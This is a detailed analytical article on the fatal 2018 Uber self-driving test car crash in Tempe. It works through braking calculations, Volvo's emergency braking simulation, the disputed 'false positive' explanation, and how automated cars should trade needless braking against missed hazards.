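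Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the technology had performed poorly. He said that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He said that several operators seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained, and that ATG rarely dismissed those who repeatedly broke the rules. He also said that a car had swerved onto a pavement and kept driving, and that ATG had "essentially ignored" this for days. Smart Cities Dive reported that he wrote that the test cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

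Uber said a manager replied to Miller's email, promising to look into his claims and telling him a review was planned. It said the crash came shortly afterwards and his concerns became part of its internal safety review (Linder (2018), in *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash*). Five days was little time to act on a long list of complaints, but ATG could have stopped testing or put a second person back in each car while it investigated.

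Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with ATG's records. Damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, but the list ATG gave the NTSB has 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months. That list covers only cars in autonomous mode, so Miller may have included damage that occurred while people were driving. ATG may also have left out minor damage.

He also wrote that operators were having to take control every one to three miles. This seems to conflict with the NTSB's explanation, since complacency is most likely when a system seldom fails, but an average can include long stretches without a takeover. On the night of the crash, the ADS had been driving for 19 minutes since Vasquez last took control.

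## Would braking have saved her?

Braking would almost certainly have saved Herzberg if it had begun at least 2.2 seconds before impact, when the Volvo could still have stopped short of her within ATG's braking limits. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first detected an emergency, stopping in time would have required harder braking than ATG allowed. Weaker braking could still have made the collision less severe.

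### How hard the car had to brake

A car braking at a constant rate from speed v needs a deceleration of v²/2d to stop within a distance d. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the Volvo was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, according to the NTSB, and its logged speed was 44.8 mph (20.0 metres per second). It therefore needed to brake at 20.0² / (2 × 74) = 2.7 m/s². The later distances in the table come from adding up the logged speeds.

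| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to impact (metres) | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) | Possible within ATG's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 74 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 | 4.2 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 | 6.8 | No |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 | 8.4 | No |

The first figure is roughly how hard a driver brakes for a traffic light. The last is close to the car's limit on that road, where police tests found it could brake at an average of about 9.0 m/s².

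The deceleration needed at 1.5 seconds before impact is slightly below ATG's braking limit of 7 m/s², but the formula assumes that the brakes reach full strength instantly. Under ATG's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, they would have taken 1.4 seconds. With that delay, the car would have needed about 40 metres to stop, and it had 28. To stop in time within both limits, it would have had to start braking no later than about 2.2 seconds before impact.

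The emergency therefore arose because the software recognised the conflict late, not because Herzberg appeared suddenly. In the earlier worked example, a straight-line forecast made 4.2 seconds before impact puts her in the Volvo's lane. That leaves two seconds to spare, and braking at about 2.5 m/s² would have been enough. ATG's rule for holding back the brakes would never have applied.

Slowing down without stopping would probably have been enough. If the car had braked at only 2 m/s² from 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have reached the point of impact a second later than it did, travelling at 23 mph. At the walking speed assumed in the worked example, Herzberg would have walked another 1.7 metres by then. She would have been near the far edge of the lane and probably clear of the car by a small margin.

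The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group backed by US insurers, made a similar point before the full log was public. IIHS (2018) argued that braking when the sensors first detected something would have given the software more time to identify Herzberg and given her more time to finish crossing.

### Braking from 1.2 seconds

The estimates below are for a case in which the software recognised the emergency no earlier than it did, but braked at once. Removing the one-second hold alone would not have achieved this, because the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent. The estimates therefore assume that ATG had dropped both rules but kept its limit of 7 m/s². They also assume that the brakes respond without delay, starting from zero, with the car travelling at 19.3 metres per second and 22.3 metres from Herzberg.

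Under the old jerk limit, the car's speed after t seconds of braking is 19.3 − 2.5t² metres per second, and it has covered 19.3t − 0.83t³ metres. It reaches her after about 1.23 seconds at 15.5 metres per second (35 mph), before its deceleration reaches 7 m/s².

Under ATG's later limit of 20 m/s³, the brakes reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. By then the car has covered 6.6 metres and slowed to 18.1 metres per second. Over the remaining 15.64 metres, its speed falls to √(18.09² − 2 × 7 × 15.64) = 10.4 metres per second, or 23 mph.

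Both results are probably a little high, because the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for its planned turn. If the emergency braking had built up from that deceleration, the impact speeds would have been about 31 and 22 mph. The table gives the results with and without this earlier slowing.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 39 mph |
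| Up to 7 m/s², old jerk limit | 31 to 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², later jerk limit | 22 to 23 mph |
| 9.0 m/s², reached instantly | Stops between 1 and 2 metres short |

On these figures, the hold and the policy of not braking for an unavoidable collision together added 4 to 8 mph to the impact speed, and the old jerk limit added another 9 to 12 mph. The split depends on which is changed first. If ATG had raised the jerk limit but kept the hold, the result would have been almost the same, because the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg when the hold ended.

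The late prediction mattered more than either. With one more second of warning, the car could have stopped within the old limits, and even 0.3 seconds more would have helped. The software planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact. If it had braked then instead, under the later jerk limit, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph.

In an early analysis for the car news site Jalopnik (2018), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars, estimated an impact speed of 15 mph. He used figures from the NTSB's preliminary report and assumed constant braking at 6.5 m/s² from 1.3 seconds before impact. His result is lower than 23 mph mainly because he assumed the brakes would reach full strength instantly.

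It is less certain how much these differences would have improved Herzberg's chances of survival. Jalopnik cites a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which a pedestrian's risk of death is 4 percent at 15 mph and 45 percent at 40 mph, with a steep rise beginning just above 20 mph. She would probably have survived an impact at 22 or 23 mph, but her chances would have improved less at 31 to 35 mph. These figures are averages over many pedestrians, and slightly more than half of those hit at 39 mph survive, so only avoiding the collision would have guaranteed her survival.

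### What Volvo's own system might have done

Volvo used a simulation to estimate how City Safety, its factory-fitted emergency braking system, would have responded if ATG's software had not switched it off. According to the NTSB, Volvo ran 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video from the car. In every variation she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

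The simulated system detected that she was on a collision course when she was 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. When the driver did not respond, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which is generous for a camera at night. In the video from the car's forward-facing cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, when she was about 38 metres away. City Safety's camera may have been able to detect her from farther away, but the simulation did not test this.

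The results also look slightly better than City Safety's stated capabilities. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians, but the Volvo was travelling at about 43.6 mph 1.4 seconds before impact. If the limit was really 70 km/h (43.5 mph), the car was almost exactly at it. The NTSB also says City Safety could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, but hitting her at less than 10 mph would have required a cut of more than 33 mph. The final report does not explain either difference.

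Track tests avoid the first problem because real sensors must detect a physical target. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. According to IIHS, the test showed that the system could brake for such a pedestrian in the dark. This is the best evidence that City Safety would have helped, although the NTSB's final report does not give the number of collisions or their speeds.

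Other tests were less like the crash. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid hitting an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph. IIHS reported that an XC90 was "extremely capable" of avoiding pedestrians in tests at 35 mph. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about 40 percent more distance to brake to a stop from 44 mph than from 37 mph.

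Even newer Volvos do not avoid every low-speed collision. According to IIHS's ratings page *2026 Volvo S90*, the 2022–26 model was traveling at 25 mph in a daytime test when a child dummy crossed its path. It slowed by 12 mph, so it still hit the dummy at about 13 mph.

Experts who commented in 2018 differed mainly in how confident they were that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash. David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, said in the institute's report that the system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". In an interview quoted by Claims Journal (2018), he was more cautious, saying it was "possible" that Herzberg would not have died. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports told Jalopnik that such a system would not necessarily have stopped in time at that speed but would certainly have made the impact less severe. The tests support Fisher's view, and the car could also realistically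 have missed Herzberg completely, because she was walking out of its path.

### Could an attentive operator have stopped the car?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The range reflects uncertainty about when the operator would first have seen her. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers tend not to look far outside their own lane. By 3.9 seconds before impact, it was on a straight section of road, and Herzberg was well within the area drivers normally scan.

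Four days after the crash, police checked how far away a driver could see a pedestrian there at night. An officer in dark clothing stood at several points along Herzberg's likely path, holding a bicycle, while a colleague drove the Volvo towards the officer. The driver reported seeing the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That is nearly twice the distance at which the car's sensors first detected Herzberg, but the driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there.

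The NTSB's estimate appears too cautious. Its figures imply that the operator had to brake fully by about 2 seconds before impact, which is close to the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop from 44 mph. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. By the calculations above, full braking could have begun as late as 1.2 seconds before impact and still stopped the car. On that basis, the operator had between about 2.7 and 4.4 seconds, minus a few tenths of a second for the brakes to take hold.

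By contrast, IIHS calculated from the dashcam video that an alert driver would still have hit Herzberg, at about 30 mph. She appears in the video about 80 feet from the car, which would have travelled 60 of those feet during a one-second reaction time, leaving 20 for braking. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than the video suggests, so an alert driver would probably have seen her much earlier.

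The Volvo's headlights may have made her harder to see. IIHS rates them poor and says good ones would have lit twice as much of the road ahead. The street lights partly made up for this, and the NTSB found that they lit her path well enough for the operator to see her moving.

### ATG's later software

By the time ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed almost everything these calculations depend on, including how the software predicted paths and how it braked in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, ATG had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash, but the report does not identify them.

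ATG simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software. It told the NTSB that the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away. The software predicted that she would cross into the Volvo's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time.

From 88 metres, the car could have stopped by braking at about 2.3 m/s², so the changes to emergency braking would have made no difference in the simulated crash. Better classification and prediction prevented the emergency. This agrees with the calculation that late prediction was the main problem.

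However, the simulation does not show which change to classification or prediction changed the result, because the September version contained several, along with other updates. ATG could have added them one at a time, for example by keeping the tracking history but leaving the old classifier in place. If the history alone had been enough to predict her path, the car would not have needed to recognise her as a pedestrian.

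It is also unclear how much of the software the simulation tested. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the simulation as using sensor data from the crash, which would have required the software to detect and classify Herzberg again. The NTSB's final report says the simulation included Herzberg's known positions. If ATG supplied those positions directly, the simulation was a weaker test of detection.

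ATG already knew what had gone wrong in Tempe when it ran the simulation. The software had to pass, but passing is weak evidence that it could have handled a different unusual case, such as someone pulling a loaded cart across the road.

### Did the changes cause more false alarms?

ATG told the NTSB that hard braking caused by wrongly detected emergencies had not increased after these changes.

That is encouraging, but ATG's statement covers only speeds of up to 25 mph, and the cars were driving on a single one-mile loop. Within ATG's later limits, a car can stop in about 11 metres from 25 mph but needs about 32 metres from 45 mph. A slower car can wait until an uncertain object is much closer before it has to brake hard, and by then the sensors usually have a clearer view of it.

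The higher jerk limit may also have meant that fewer situations counted as emergencies. At 25 mph, stopping within the old limits took about 16 metres. If ATG still defined an emergency as anything the car could not avoid within its limits, an obstacle 13 metres away would have been an emergency before the change but not after it.

Neither NTSB report gives the number of false alarms before or after the changes, or the distance the cars drove. Without those figures, a real increase could have gone unnoticed, especially if false alarms were rare on such a short, familiar route.

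## Was she dismissed as a false positive?

ATG's software did not dismiss Herzberg as a false positive as most people would understand the phrase, because it never discarded her as unreal or as something harmless like a plastic bag. It tracked her for the 5.6 seconds before the crash, but for about four of those seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the Volvo's way. When it finally recognised an emergency, a rule that ATG had written to deal with false alarms held back the brakes. The term "false positive" fits only that last second, and only loosely.

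### How the claim began

The claim goes back to 7 May 2018, seven weeks after the crash, when Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Uber had found the likely cause. He cited two unnamed people briefed on the matter. *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (Templeton, 2018) quotes the main passage. Efrati wrote that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg but that the software decided it "didn't need to react right away". Self-driving software can ignore "false positives", which he defined as objects in the car's path that would not be a problem, such as a floating plastic bag. Uber executives believed the company had tuned its system to react less to these objects. One of the two sources said the tuning had gone too far and the car had reacted too slowly.

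Efrati described a general setting in the software and a late reaction, and left readers to connect the two. He did not write that the software had classified Herzberg as a false positive. His account was also indirect, since he reported what executives believed, as relayed by people who had attended a briefing or heard about one.

Other outlets soon drew the connection explicitly. Jalopnik, in *Uber Self-Driving Car 'Detected' Pedestrian Killed In Crash*, quoted Efrati accurately but wrote in its headline that the car had "Decided It Didn't Need To Stop". Fox Business, in *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw*, left out the words "right away", which changed a delayed reaction into no reaction. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona...*, wrote that the system was "overly inclined to dismiss objects in its path".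 The version that lasted came from Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber's self-driving crash* (2018), in which the software "classified her as a 'false positive'" and decided it did not need to stop. Fox News wrote that Uber had programmed the car to ignore her.

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who later estimated the impact speed, was more careful. In an email excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Uber sets safety review; media report says software cited in fatal crash*, he wrote that the leak raised the question of whether the software had detected something but misclassified it as "something other than a human", a possibility closer to what the log later showed.

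Uber told reporters that it could not discuss the specifics while it was cooperating with the NTSB, so for the next 17 days nobody with access to the data corrected any of this. Templeton took the leak as true "as far as it goes" and thought the software had most probably classified Herzberg as "not an obstacle", as it might a bird. This puzzled him, because she was much larger than a bird or a bag and moved much more steadily. He also considered whether the software had recognised the rubbish bags on her bicycle and taken them to be floating in the air, but doubted it. One of his readers, who signed himself Dan, distrusted the leak altogether. Dan thought it was meant to suggest that Uber could solve the problem by turning up the sensitivity. He expected the real cause to be "something completely different from simply sensor tuning", and the published evidence supports him.

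### What the NTSB added and corrected

The NTSB's preliminary report, issued on 24 May 2018, stated that the software had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. This was already hard to reconcile with Ars Technica's version, because there would have been no reason for emergency braking if the software had dismissed her as a false positive. The report did not mention false positives, tuning or plastic bags.

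A new version of the false-positive explanation appeared in Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018). From Uber's explanation that it restricted emergency braking to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", the article inferred that Uber's lidar system "obviously also suffers from false positives". That was a reasonable guess about why Uber had restricted the brakes, and ATG later confirmed that false alarms were its concern. The article then described the problem as a choice between two mistakes: braking for a bicycle that is not there, and failing to detect one that is. In the last second before the crash, the Volvo correctly detected a bicycle but did not brake, so it made neither of these mistakes.

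The final report of November 2019 corrected several details. It also added the list of predicted paths and the reason for the hold on braking, the two things most relevant to the claim.

| | Preliminary report (May 2018) | Final report (November 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Labels | Unknown object, vehicle, bicycle | The same three, with repeated switching |
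| Predicted paths | "Varying expectations", without details | A timed list, with the tracking history lost at each new label |
| Emergency recognised | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| What counted as an emergency | Braking above 6.5 m/s² | Braking above 7 m/s², or jerk above 5 m/s³ |
| Why the car did not brake hard | Uber had not enabled emergency braking | A one-second hold, then no hard braking for an unavoidable collision |
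| Alert to the operator | None | None when the hold began, one when it ended |
| False alarms | Not mentioned | ATG's reason for the hold |

The final report therefore mentions false alarms as a reason for restricting the brakes, not as a description of how the software perceived Herzberg. The NTSB wrote at one point that ATG had designed the system to suppress braking "to reduce false positives", and a reader could easily take that phrase as confirmation of the 2018 story.

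By then another explanation was circulating, that the software could not recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Templeton had repeated it, but after the NTSB's hearing he withdrew it in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (Templeton, 2019). He wrote that the system could classify people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians but never did so with Herzberg, probably because she was walking a bicycle.

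### What the log supports

"Dismissed as a false positive" could mean that the software discarded its detection of Herzberg as unreal, treated her as real but irrelevant, or delayed its response in case the emergency was a false alarm.

Nothing in the public record suggests that the software dismissed her as a false positive. If it had, her entry in the log should have disappeared or stopped changing. Instead, the software kept updating her label and predicted path, and 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her. A filter does not seem to have delayed the first detection either, because the lidar first detected her when the Volvo was about 100 metres away, close to the lidar's stated range. The NTSB did not publish the raw sensor data, so a filter may have removed some individual reflections, but not enough to make the software lose track of her.

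The log shows that the software judged her irrelevant. In every entry from 5.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed her outside the Volvo's path. It either expected her to travel along the next lane, like traffic the car had no reason to brake for, or treated her as a stationary object.

ATG's rule that an "other" object mattered only if it was directly in the car's path is the part of the published design closest to what Efrati described, since it would have let the car pass roadside rubbish without reacting. But the rule explains only part of what happened, because the software classified Herzberg as "other" for between 1.3 and 2.5 of the 5.6 seconds. For most of the remaining time, it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, and a setting that made it less responsive to plastic bags should not have affected its response to either.

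Calling this a false positive is also misleading, because the error was a miss. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly detected an object but had not identified it as a hazard, so it had raised no alarm.

The forecast was only one reason the car kept its speed. A reader of Templeton's blog pointed out that a car should not pass a stopped vehicle in the next travel lane at 40 mph, and the Volvo was travelling at about 44. So even if Herzberg had been the stationary vehicle the software sometimes took her for, a careful driver might have slowed down.

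The log also records the delayed response, from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, ATG's hold allowed the system to abandon a severe manoeuvre during this time if the hazard "resolved itself or was deemed false". The software did not dismiss its alarm about Herzberg as false at this step, the only one in the published design at which it could have done so.

### Templeton and his critic

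After the NTSB published its findings, Templeton criticized the accuracy of the early stories in *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*. In the comments, he and a reader argued at length about whether the leak to The Information had been wrong.

Templeton's case rests on how self-driving cars normally deal with false positives, which is to look for evidence about the particular object. The software may recognise a cloud of exhaust in the lidar data, for example, or disregard a radar echo from an overhead sign because the sign is on its map. ATG's hold, however, applied to every emergency, real or not. In Templeton's words, "it did not reduce false positives, it eliminated brake jabs". He concluded that anyone who understood the fault would not have brought up blowing rubbish, so either the source was mistaken or the NTSB had left something out. He also suggested to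 The Information's reporter that the site might have misunderstood its source, which the reporter disputed.

The reader replied that Templeton was adding words to the story. Efrati had written that the car reacted too slowly because of a measure against false positives, and a one-second hold on braking fits that description. The reader also argued that a car cannot single out false positives, because a false positive is by definition something the car takes to be real. It can avoid reacting to them only by holding back on a whole class of detections, including the real ones. The reader considered blowing rubbish a good example, because a bag has often gone a second later. The reader thought a delay of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds would be sensible, much as a driver may start to move a foot towards the brake and then recognise a plastic bag, but a full second was far too long.

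The reader has the stronger argument about the wording of the leak. "Right away" and "didn't react fast enough" both suggest a delay, and Templeton was partly criticising how other outlets had interpreted the story. The reader is also right that holding back every alarm to filter out the false ones is still a form of suppression, because for one second the car responded to Herzberg exactly as it would have to something that wasn't there.

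A false detection would probably have disappeared by the end of the one-second hold, and the car would have driven on. Because Herzberg was still there, the software followed ATG's procedure for a real hazard that the car could no longer avoid. The claim that a car cannot tell false positives from real hazards is therefore too strong. It may be unable to tell them apart at first, but it often can with more data, and the hold was meant to give it time to collect that data.

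Templeton is right about what caused the collision, and the reader largely agreed with him on this. He traced the emergency to the software's failure to follow Herzberg's movement across the road. In his account of the NTSB hearing, he gave this more weight than the wrong labels. He wrote that classification errors happen all the time and that tracking is supposed to make up for them. By the time the hold began, the car could no longer stop within ATG's limits. If the leak was about the hold, it described a real fault, but not the one that created the emergency.

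The NTSB describes most of the new labels as a "changed classification" of an object, which suggests that the software could still link the detections. It lost the object's history because ATG's design excluded it. The reader doubted that tracking would have been so easy, because the software has to match each detection to earlier ones, and a bicycle seen side-on at night may not look like one object. This is a fair point about tracking in general, but the log contains little evidence for it here.

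Templeton's other possibility, that the NTSB left something out, remains open. ATG never published the thresholds for its labels, and a change in tuning might have made the software fall back on "other" more readily. That would support the leak better than the public record does. But the harm would still have come from the forecast of her path, not from the software dismissing her as a false positive.

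### Why the description matters for the remedy

In short, the software detected Herzberg but wrongly predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, and then delayed braking in case the emergency was a false alarm.

An engineer who believed instead that the software had discarded her would make it more sensitive, for example by letting it report objects on weaker evidence. In Tempe this would have gained almost nothing, because the lidar already reported her at about 100 metres. It would probably also have caused more false alarms, giving ATG more reason to keep the delay before braking.

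Removing the hold is a better remedy, but it isn't sufficient. By the earlier estimates, even a car that braked immediately, without the hold, would have hit her at more than 20 mph under ATG's later jerk limit. By the same estimates, a correct forecast three seconds before impact would have let the car stop even with the hold in place.

In its forecasts, ATG's later software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing midblock. That change alone would probably not have helped Herzberg, because the software in use at the time of the crash never labelled her a pedestrian. Templeton likewise wrote that the missing goal "played no role in this accident". Keeping her tracking history could have helped whatever the label, if the software gave it enough weight.

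The choice of warning for the operator also depends on the diagnosis. In May 2018, while he still accepted the leak, Templeton suggested that the car could beep whenever it identified an obstacle but concluded that it need not slow down. He expected such beeps to be rare, and they might have been if the software had been dismissing a solid object in its own lane as rubbish. But most of the time the software treated Herzberg like any other traffic in the next lane. If the car beeped for that, it would beep at almost every vehicle it passed, and the operator would soon ignore the beeps.

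## When should a car brake for something that is probably nothing?

A car should brake for a hazard that is probably not real if the harm from the collisions this prevents outweighs the harm from the needless stops it causes. The more harmful a collision is relative to a needless stop, the lower the probability of a real hazard needed to justify braking. A developer that holds back the brakes has implicitly put a value on both harms.

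### Why most alarms are false

Real emergencies are rare, so even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a car's software flags a possible emergency 100,000 times, and one trigger in 1,000 is real. A second check then examines every trigger. It confirms 99 percent of the real hazards and rejects 99 percent of the false ones. (The figures are hypothetical, because ATG never published its own.)

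| | Real hazard | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Check confirms it | 99 | 999 |
| Check rejects it | 1 | 98,901 |

The check reports 99 percent of real hazards (its recall), but only 9 percent of its reports are real (its precision). A report raises the chance that a hazard is real from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, which is a large improvement, but an engineer who found ten false reports for every real one might conclude that the check was poor. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of triggers that are real, is only 0.1 percent. If one trigger in ten were real, the same check would have a precision of 92 percent.

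### How likely does the hazard have to be?

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, c the cost of a needless stop and C the cost of a miss. If the car brakes, it wastes a stop with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If it does not brake, the expected cost is pC. Braking is the better choice when pC is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

p > c/(c + C)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for braking is 1/10,001, or about 0.01 percent. A trigger with a 0.1 percent chance of being real is well above that, so the car should brake, even though 999 of every 1,000 such stops will be needless. Together, those 999 stops do about a tenth as much harm as the one collision avoided would have done. If a miss is only 500 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.2 percent and the car should not brake, because the 999 needless stops would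 do about twice as much harm as the collision.

Either ratio could be reasonable. If one needless hard stop in 100 led to a rear-end collision, and such a collision did on average a hundredth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, the ratio would be 10,000. In dense, fast traffic, the figures might be one stop in 20 and a twenty-fifth of the harm, which gives 500. The harm from a stop also changes from moment to moment, since hard braking on an empty road does little more than jolt the passengers. ATG's Volvo had two rear-facing radars, according to the NTSB. It could in principle have braked more readily when nobody was behind it, but the agency describes no such adjustment.

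ATG's rule of delaying braking for one second could therefore have been rational or reckless, depending on how common false alarms were and how much harm braking for them would have done, but the NTSB's account of the rule includes neither figure.

An operator who can step in reduces the average harm from a missed hazard. But if a collision is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, and the hazard has a 0.1 percent chance of being real, holding back the brakes makes sense only if the operator catches more than 90 percent of real emergencies. Rafaela Vasquez was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so she could not have caught nearly that many.

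The formula also assumes that braking prevents the collision. If braking prevents only a share r of the harm, the threshold rises to c/(c + rC). If C is 10,000 times c and braking prevents a fifth of the harm, the threshold is still about 0.05 percent. ATG's policy of not braking hard when a collision was unavoidable amounted to setting r to zero.

This approach needs a reliable value of p, but software is most likely to get p wrong for objects it has rarely encountered, including some of the most dangerous ones.

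### What waiting costs

More evidence can make it unnecessary to settle how much worse a collision is than needless braking. In the example, a trigger has a 9 percent chance of being real if the check confirms it, far above both thresholds, and about a 0.001 percent chance if the check rejects it, far below both. But collecting evidence takes time, and the Volvo was travelling at 19.3 metres per second when ATG's software recognised the emergency in Tempe.

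In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) argue that this conflict is inherent in any vehicle that combines several sensors. One camera may detect a pedestrian who is not yet in another camera's view, and the computers need time to reconcile the two. Cooper and Levy borrow a comparison from computer science, in which several photographers piece together a picture of a sky full of migrating birds. If they work slowly, they can count each bird once, but if they hurry, some birds may appear twice. Engineers have to decide how much accuracy is enough, and Cooper and Levy want regulators to have the tools to examine that decision.

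The consequences of waiting to brake depend on how far away the hazard is. The table shows how hard a car travelling at 19.3 metres per second must brake to stop in time, assuming the brakes reach full strength at once.

| Distance when the software first suspects a hazard | Braking at once (m/s²) | After 0.3 seconds (m/s²) | After 1 second (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
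| 60 metres | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 40 metres | 4.7 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 30 metres | 6.2 | 7.7 | 17.4 |

A one-second wait makes little difference at 80 metres. After the same wait at 40 metres, the Volvo would need all the braking it could achieve on Mill Avenue to stop, and at 30 metres it could not stop in time. A better rule than a fixed delay would let the software wait only while the car could still stop. With braking of 7 m/s², that allows 1.7 seconds at 60 metres and 0.7 seconds at 40. ATG's hold instead began only when the car could no longer stop within ATG's limits.

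Sequential testing is another alternative to a fixed delay. The software updates the odds that a hazard is real with every new reading and acts as soon as they cross a threshold. Suppose the sensors take ten readings a second, and that a real hazard appears in 90 percent of them and a false one in 30 percent. Each reading then multiplies the odds by three if the object appears and divides them by seven if it doesn't.

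The odds that the hazard is real start at 1 to 999. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the odds are better than 1 to 500. A single reading raises them to 1 to 333, which is enough, and the car travels less than two metres in that time. Waiting until the hazard is more likely real than not would take seven such readings in a row and 13.5 metres. After a full second of them, the odds would be 59 to 1 in favour of a real hazard, far above the 1 to 500 needed to justify braking.

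This calculation treats each reading as independent evidence, so it often overstates how much repeated readings add. A plastic bag may blow away within a second, but a steel plate in the road reflects radar almost the same way each time. Seven readings of the plate might provide little more evidence than one, and a different kind of sensor would help more than a longer wait.

### Alerts and light braking

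The car can also respond in stages. Light braking does less harm than full braking if there turns out to be no hazard, because drivers behind have more time to react. The car can therefore start braking lightly on weaker evidence than it would need to brake fully.

Braking lightly while waiting also reduces how hard the car must brake later. If the car that detects a possible hazard 40 metres ahead brakes at 2 m/s² during its one-second wait, it then needs 6.9 m/s² to stop in time instead of 9.0, just inside ATG's braking limit. If the hazard disappears, the car has lost about 4.5 mph.

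An alert is an even milder response. In Volvo's simulation of the crash, its City Safety system warned the driver 1.1 seconds before it started to brake. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* will require a similar sequence, in which the car warns the driver with a sound and a red symbol and then brakes by itself if a collision is imminent.

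But alerts become less useful if many of them are false. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) compares two laboratory experiments with videos of road scenes. When every video contained a hazard, participants took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond to a correctly timed warning. When only half did, they took 1.67 seconds to respond to a correct warning. At the Uber car's speed in Tempe, a car travels about 27 metres in the extra time. The experiments differed in other ways, so the rarer hazards may not explain all of the delay, but hazards are far rarer on real roads than in either experiment.

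### The case against braking too readily

Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions and startle other drivers into making mistakes. Drivers may also stop trusting automatic braking and turn it off. The new US standard will prevent most drivers from doing so, even if false alarms remain, because manufacturers may fit an off switch only in a few cases, such as for police vehicles and towing.

ATG's earlier crashes look at first like strong evidence for caution. ATG recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. Other vehicles hit the test car from behind in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. The test car hit something in the remaining two. In one, it struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane from the bicycle lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming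 vehicle and steered into a parked car.

Needless braking would be expected to cause rear-end crashes, but the record does not show that it caused any of these 25. To use them as evidence, ATG would have needed to know how many followed a false alarm and how often human drivers on the same roads were hit from behind.

The dates of the rear-end strikes might also have helped, but the NTSB's final report gives only the total for the whole period. If Business Insider's account is right, ATG turned off hard braking in November 2017, more than a year into this period. A fall in rear-end strikes after that would have suggested that hard braking had been causing some of them.

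### Phantom braking and the US rules

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes hard for no real obstacle. The problem is well known, but there is little public data on how often it happens.

On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed giving major carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet the new automatic emergency braking standard. In the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, but published no counts of either. It mentioned test results only for misses. In preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

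Complaints from drivers are a poor substitute for such data. According to Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*, an earlier NHTSA investigation of about 250,000 Freightliner trucks began with 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle. That is about one for every 14,000 trucks, but nobody knows how many other drivers had the same experience and did not complain, or how far the trucks had driven.

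The standard limits false braking but tests for it in only two situations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, 2.4 metres wide and 3.7 metres long. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Both tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h (50 mph). The car fails if its automatic braking slows it by at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) more than the driver's braking alone would.

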